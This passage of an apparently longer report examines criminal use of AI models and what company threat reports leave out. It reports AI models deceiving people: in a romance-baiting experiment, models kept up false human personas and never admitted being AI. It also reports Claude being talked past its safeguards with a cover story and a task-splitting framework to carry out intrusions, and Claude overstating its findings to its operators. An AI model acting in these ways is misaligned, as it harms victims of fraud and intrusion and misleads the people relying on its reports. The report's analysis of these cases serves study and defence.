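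Victims can say how much they lost, but they usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them, so totals from complaints or payments can't easily separate AI fraud from other fraud. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. The estimate suggests an enormous problem, but it covers part of the period before ChatGPT was in wide use and includes scams that involved no AI.

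Comparing complaints before and after ChatGPT's release doesn't solve this. Hughes and colleagues mention a study that found more reports of cryptocurrency scams after the release, but the compounds were also hiring and spreading to new countries in those years, which alone could explain the increase.

### Three companies' views of uplift

The companies themselves describe AI's contribution differently. In October 2025 OpenAI said criminals were adding AI to old methods to work faster. In March 2026 Microsoft emphasised that people were still in control. In September 2026 Anthropic argued that AI had closed the gap in labour and tools between small groups and large, skilled teams.

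These statements can be reconciled because OpenAI described the methods, Microsoft described who made the decisions, and Anthropic addressed how many people an attack requires. The FortiGate attacker fits all three descriptions. He or she guessed passwords, chose to launch the campaign, and had AI write tools that would normally have required a team.

The main disagreement is about how much difference AI makes. Independent evidence supports Anthropic's claims about labour in at least some cases, but gives less support to any claim that AI replaces skill. The attacker Amazon described failed against well-protected networks, the beginners in the Talos logs got stuck, and the forum members in CrimeBB mostly preferred existing scripts. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* likewise found that AI was useful to criminals when they combined it with expertise.

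None of this evidence measures uplift, because it doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Suppose 100 beginners try to break into companies with a model's help and 10 succeed, but 8 of those 10 would have succeeded with free tools and no model. Investigators may find AI involved at every step of the 10 break-ins, and each case report could be entirely accurate. But the model would have added only 2 break-ins, and nobody could discover this by studying the 10 more closely.

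The FortiGate case has the same problem. Criminals were using automatic password guessers long before language models existed, so the same person would probably have broken into some of the 600 devices without AI. AWS infers from the number and variety of the tools that AI made a large difference. This is reasonable evidence of how much code one person could produce, but poor evidence of how many extra victims there were.

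Researchers could measure how much a model helps beginners by randomly giving half of a group access to it, letting the other half use ordinary search engines and tools, and setting both the same legal exercise. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more ambitious or more skilled than those who don't. AISI's tests measure what a model can do by itself, not how much it helps a person.

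### A model and a human compete for trust

Gressel and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in an experiment on romance baiting. They recruited volunteers from a university and its networks and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes each per day over seven days. One partner was a person and the other was a model, but the volunteers believed both were human. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

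The researchers mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising earlier chats. Their software split long replies into short messages, added small typing mistakes, waited before answering and sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet. Both partners had invented personalities and a daily plan based on real scammers' handbooks. The conversations stayed platonic, and nobody asked for money.

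At the end, the volunteers filled in standard questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. On average, they rated the model higher for overall trust. The table gives the p-values, which are the chances of seeing a difference at least this large if the two partners were really equal.

| What the questionnaires measured | p-value |
|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.004 |
| Overall trust | 0.007 |
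| Feeling of connection | 0.020 |
| Reliability | 0.076 |
| Trust in online communication | 0.085 |

The results for emotional trust, connection and the overall score are statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, while those for the other two measures are inconclusive. The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, and several described it as a very good listener.

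On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for the fake investment platforms that scammers use. The model persuaded 46% of the 22 volunteers and the human persuaded 18%, which works out to 10 and 4 people. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but the sample is small and the significance depends on how many volunteers complied with both partners. A standard test for paired answers gives a p-value of about 0.03 if all 4 who complied with the human also complied with the model, and 0.07 if only 3 did. The apps were also different, a puzzle game from the human and a productivity app from the model, so some volunteers may simply have wanted one more than the other.

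A more serious weakness is that the human partners weren't scammers. They were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular work duties. Workers in a scam compound have months of practice and face punishment if they miss their targets. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the partners probably did worse than a real gang would. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a model can win more trust in a week than a briefly trained person can, but not that it can win more than a professional.

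It also compares a model working alone with a person working alone. The scammers in the interviews already use ChatGPT to write their messages, so the practical question for a gang is whether to replace a worker who uses a model with a model alone. Testing that would require a third kind of partner, a person with access to a model.

Some volunteers briefly suspected that they were talking to AI, but nearly all decided that the partner was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 picked the right one, which the researchers attribute to hindsight. But guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the chats must have contained clues that people could use once they had a reason to look. A warning at the right moment might therefore protect some victims.

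The researchers also tested whether safeguards would catch such a scam. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the instructions from the experiment and asked each one whether it was an AI, using five phrasings 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI. This independently supports Anthropic's finding that Claude almost always stayed in character on the dating apps.

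They then ran 250 invented romance-baiting conversations through three filters that AI companies offer to app developers. None of the filters correctly identified any of the romance scams, although Meta's had caught 97.6% of invented tax scams, which tend to contain threats and urgent demands. The few messages they flagged were innocent, such as a friendly joke that one filter classed as harassment. These filters check messages, not accounts, so a provider might still notice the operation in another way, such as by its volume of requests.

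## What the reports leave out and why companies publish them

Outside investigators can check only a few of the companies' cases. For the rest, readers depend on what the company chose to publish. The two tables compare seven reports, with one case from each, on nine things a reader would want to know. A dash means there seems to be no clear public answer. GTG-1002 is an espionage case, but it started the biggest argument over whether such reports can be trusted.

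| Case | Victims | Money lost | Time from first misuse to detection | How the company found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025, GTG-2002 | At least 17 organisations, "potentially" | Demands only, no payments reported | — | Investigators' own searches |
| Anthropic, November 2025, GTG-1002 | About 30 targets, a handful breached | None reported | — | The length of the attack triggered detection |
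| OpenAI, February 2026, Date Bait | Perhaps hundreds of targets at a time | Thousands of dollars a day, by the scammers' account | — | — |
| Google, May 2026, zero-day exploit | None known | None known | — | — |
| OpenAI, July 2026, Poipet network | Perhaps hundreds of targets | Thousands of dollars from some individuals, unverified | — | Tip from WhatsApp |
| Microsoft, September 2026, Storm-3168 | One organisation | — | — | A victim's cloud records |
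| Anthropic, September 2026, GTG-50014 | Several companies and thousands of their customers | No payments reported | — | — |

| Case | Compliance and refusals | Indicators of compromise | Grounds for attribution | Referral to authorities | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | No rate | Shared with partners | No suspect named | — | — |
| GTG-1002 | No rate, Claude accepted a cover story | Shared privately | None in the report | Yes | — |
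| Date Bait | No rate | Names of the fake services | Some users said they were scam workers in Cambodia | General promise to cooperate | — |
| Zero-day exploit | Not visible to Google | — | Group not named | — | No ban reported |
| Poipet network | — | Shared with partners | Public reporting on scam compounds, among other clues | Yes | — |
| Storm-3168 | Not visible to Microsoft | — | A label, no named suspect | — | No ban reported |
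| GTG-50014 | No rate | Published | Shared methods and aims | Yes | — |

Some of these gaps are unavoidable because each company sees only part of a crime. But a provider that bans an account can check when the account first made a harmful request and how often the model refused. Neither detail seems to be public for any of the seven cases, though both would help outsiders judge how well the company's safeguards worked.

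Companies may have good reasons for withholding some of this information. Explaining how they found one criminal helps others avoid detection. To calculate a refusal rate, staff would have to decide which of thousands of requests were harmful. These reasons are much weaker for withholding how long it took to ban a user after the first clearly harmful request, since publishing that would reveal little to criminals.

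The time a developer takes to detect and stop misuse probably varies widely. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described a Chinese group that used Claude against Vietnamese telecoms companies and government databases during a nine-month campaign. In another case, its automated checks banned two accounts belonging to a North Korean group before they had sent any requests. In a third, malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude writing it, so even a provider that responds the next day may be too late.

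Anthropic's routine checks apparently missed both the Vietnamese campaign and GTG-2002. Its investigators found them through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning that they went looking for suspicious activity themselves.

When the companies do describe a refusal, the user often carries on. OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Anthropic reported that Claude refused to name real people as militants for a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, so the user switched to claims from anonymous sources.

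The second refusal may still have protected the people concerned, but one example doesn't show how much the safeguards slow criminals down. A company could truthfully report "Claude refused" whether Claude had refused 900 of a scammer's 1,000 requests or only one, though the scammer would lose a lot of time in the first case and barely notice the second.

The North Korean group is a rare case in which something is known about what happened after a ban. It abandoned its two remaining accounts without using them. The ban may have denied the group Claude's help, but its campaign continued, and outside researchers have since counted more than 140 victims.

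Other banned users open new accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks that do this to copy Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A small romance scam doesn't need such a large network, but scammers can get access through resellers, as the dating-app studio did.

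### Who is missing from the reports

Anthropic warns that its published cases "aren't typical misuse", but this warning is only about how it chose among the cases it had found. The people it never found probably behave differently from those it did. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 because the attack was so sustained, and a criminal who sends only a few requests a day is more likely to go unnoticed.

The reports also miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers, unless those people use a commercial service as well. The Chinese law enforcement campaigns that OpenAI described relied partly on locally run models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI learned this only because one participant used ChatGPT to edit the campaigns' status reports, and it would probably have had nothing to publish otherwise.

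Some business customers have agreements that the provider won't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Automatic filters can still check a request as it arrives, but investigators can't go back a month later to see what else the same user asked. A thief who steals such a customer's key might get the same privacy. When customers use a model through a cloud company, the model's developer may not see the conversations.

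xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek don't appear to publish regular reports on criminal misuse of their models. Meta has for years published reports on deceptive networks that it removes from Facebook and Instagram, including some that used AI-generated material. But it doesn't appear to publish similar reports on what criminals ask its models to do.

Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek can't monitor the open-weight models they have released. This only partly excuses them, because all three also run their own chatbots, as xAI does with Grok. The public learned from CrowdStrike, not from DeepSeek or xAI, that the two companies' models were used in the South Korean bank thefts.

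A company can therefore look safer by publishing nothing. A ranking of AI models by the number of publicly reported crimes would put ChatGPT and Claude near the top, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic publish so much. It would be very weak evidence of which models criminals prefer.

### What companies gain and lose by publishing

Anthropic says it publishes these reports because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse and hopes to help other developers and governments recognise similar activity. But companies can have several motives at once, and some of the less noble ones are visible in what they publish.

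A report that Claude can break into companies also advertises how capable Claude is. At the end of its November 2025 report on GTG-1002, Anthropic asked why it should keep developing models that people can misuse in this way. It answered that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and mentioned that its investigators had used Claude extensively in the case. It also advised security teams to try AI for tasks such as detecting threats, which may be good advice but also helps Anthropic sell its products.

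Much of what the companies publish would make poor advertising, though. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had exaggerated its findings and claimed to have passwords that didn't work. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that AI-generated content had not been decisive in the scams and influence operations it reported. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, mainly because some of the accounts posting them were more popular. The wish to advertise explains the tone of some reports, especially Anthropic's, better than it explains their contents.

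Microsoft and Google have a more direct commercial interest because they sell security products, and Microsoft has used its $4 billion fraud figure to promote its defences. Still, their reports can help people who buy nothing from them. Everyone who used the vulnerable tool in Google's zero-day case could install the patch.

Threat reports can also strengthen a company's position with lawmakers. Thirteen days after Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case, senior Republicans cited its findings when they asked Anthropic and Google to testify before Congress, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Axios reported that at the hearing on 17 December, Logan Graham of Anthropic asked for faster and more confidential ways to share information about AI threats with the government and other companies.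 Royal Hansen of Google wanted more industry-wide security standards.

Sharing threat information is a fairly modest request that could help competitors too. But The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He told an American senator who had reacted with alarm that people seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour their own companies, were manipulating him.

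The GTG-1002 report contains little to support LeCun's claim. In it, Anthropic recommended using AI for defence, investing in safeguards and sharing information. It did not call for a new law or for limits on open-weight models. A company can lobby in private for measures it leaves out of its reports, but LeCun would need other evidence to show that Anthropic was doing so. He also had an interest of his own, because he worked for a company that gave away open-weight models.

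The conflict of interest is much clearer in Anthropic's complaints about distillation. In September 2026 it accused seven Chinese AI labs, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of trying to copy Claude. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. They peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

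That is up to about 860 exchanges per account per day, far more than most people would type. The volume is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show who ran the accounts. Anthropic was the investigator, the alleged victim and a competitor of the accused. It also published the accusation in a report on scams, spying and weapons, which may make a commercial dispute look more like a crime.

Publishing can also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about GTG-1002, since no victim seems to have publicly blamed Claude, but it reported that Claude had helped break into companies and government agencies. It also disclosed that Claude had kept up its romantic act with people in distress on the dating apps. Admissions like these deserve more trust than claims that flatter the company, because the company has less reason to invent them.

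But these admissions nearly always end in success, because the company writes about people it has caught. An unsuccessful investigation would probably not become a case report. A company that wanted to be fully open about its failures could publish a list of the cases that outsiders found first, such as the theft of Mexican government data that Gambit apparently uncovered.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

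On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group got into a handful of them. Anthropic believed this attack was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention.

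The attackers had built a program that divided an attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Claude used ordinary open-source hacking tools for much of the work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning to a break-in, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to keep.

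Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Security researchers soon objected that they couldn't check any of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that the report had no indicators of compromise and described standard techniques that existing tools could detect. Another specialist, who writes as djnn, argued that the main purpose of a threat report is to help others find the same attack on their own networks. Anthropic had published no suspicious domains or file fingerprints and had not named the hacking tools.

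Other investigators had published more. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier about a group with suspected links to China. Volexity included indicators and explained why it thought the hackers were using a language model. It cited their speed, the variety of their campaigns and some nonsensical decisions, and acknowledged that no single clue was conclusive.

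Some researchers and AI practitioners went further and called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). This seems unlikely, because Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and the authorities, and any of them could have exposed an invented attack. It's much more plausible that Anthropic described a real attack too dramatically.

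Most of the argument was about how much the AI had done alone. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* both covered experts' doubts about this. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, praised Anthropic for disclosing the case. But she noted that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in, or how reliable Claude's work had been.

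Anthropic's wording made the problem worse. In the full report, it wrote that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work, but in the shorter version on its website, it wrote that AI performed 80% to 90% of "the campaign". The campaign also included choosing the targets and building the framework, which people did. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests but didn't publish the calculation.

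Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, was more careful in an interview. He called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic", according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, and said that people had done the hardest part, building the framework. He thought the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. CyberScoop counted at least four steps at which a person checked Claude's work or sent it back to do more.

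Klein's description fits the evidence better than the headline claim. Claude seems to have done most of the work within each attack, using a system that skilled people had built and supervised. This could still be serious, because the attackers could use the same framework against many targets. But the case gives little support to Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups could now do the same, since these attackers were evidently experienced.

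Anthropic also corrected an error the day after publication. In the website version, it had written that the AI made "thousands of requests per second" at its peak. It changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The original rate was therefore at least hundreds of times too high. At two requests a second, 5,000 requests would take about 42 minutes, so the peak may have been short.

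A few requests a second is still too fast for a person to type, so the corrected figure still supports the claim that the attack was automated. But the correction weakens Anthropic's argument that the speed "proves" the AI was working autonomously. The framework could have sent Claude a long list of narrow tasks at the same rate, leaving it few real decisions.

Anthropic's attribution to China was just as hard to check. SC Media noted that Anthropic claimed high confidence without explaining its method, and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the finding. Klein later told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that the targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

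The working hours are weak evidence, since anyone can keep to a schedule. Overlapping infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic published none. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted attention. Or they may just have wanted the best tool available and expected their cover story to work.

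MITRE has since added the campaign to its catalogue and attributes it to an actor with a "likely China nexus", which is a weaker claim than Anthropic's original one. The entry closely resembles Anthropic's report, which suggests that MITRE relied on it and did not independently confirm the attribution. In September 2026, Anthropic itself called the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored activity, without explaining the softer wording.

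Klein answered the complaint about missing indicators by saying that Anthropic had shared them under information-sharing agreements with technology firms, research labs and others, but didn't want to give them to the general public. Secrecy can help if an attacker is still using the same servers, but it means a small company without such an agreement can't search its own records for them. Anthropic had published a ransomware seller's website and email address three months earlier, so it had no general rule against publishing such details.

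In September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for several groups, including GTG-50014 and the Russian spies it tracks as GTG-20006. This largely answers Beaumont's objection for those cases. But Anthropic published none for GTG-1002 or for GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who spied on foreign governments. It did give much better evidence of who was behind GTG-10007, tracing the operators to the city of Changsha and identifying two of them as computing students.

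Indicators can't settle the argument about Claude's autonomy. A company that finds one of the attacker's internet addresses in its records can confirm that somebody attacked it from there, but not whether Claude or a person chose the next step. To answer Easterly's questions, Anthropic would have to publish anonymised session records with the failures and human corrections left in, or let an independent investigator examine them.

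The GTG-20006 case has some outside support. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel wifi. If the two companies investigated separately, this match is more convincing than a list of addresses from a single company.

### What the law requires

No law seems to require AI developers to publish reports like these. The main new laws on advanced AI require companies to report some serious incidents to officials, but these laws focus on disasters.

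California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The category closest to ordinary crime, harm from a "catastrophic risk", requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law mentions extortion and theft, including theft by deception, but only when a model commits them with no meaningful human oversight.

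None of the financial cases with known figures comes close to the threshold. If all 17 organisations in the GTG-2002 case had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the threshold. A person also directed the operation. Even when a developer must report an incident, the report goes to state officials and doesn't have to be public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report. It is no more likely than California's approach to cover a romance scam or a typical extortion case.

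The European Union's AI Act is broader. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. These include serious harm to people's health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no $1 billion threshold, and the harm can be indirect. A large theft of medical records might therefore qualify, although it's unclear how far the rule covers crimes people commit with a model that is working normally. A scam that costs one person a few thousand dollars probably wouldn't qualify.

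Sharing threat information in the United States is otherwise largely voluntary. A 2015 law encourages it by protecting companies from some legal liability when they share data about cyber threats. At the December 2025 hearing, Representative Shri Thanedar warned that the law would expire the next month and called for a ten-year extension, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

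Victims often have stricter disclosure duties than AI developers. A hospital whose patient records are stolen, for example, usually has to notify a regulator and the patients, but it may not know that the thief used an AI model. A developer that knows this has no general duty to tell the patients.
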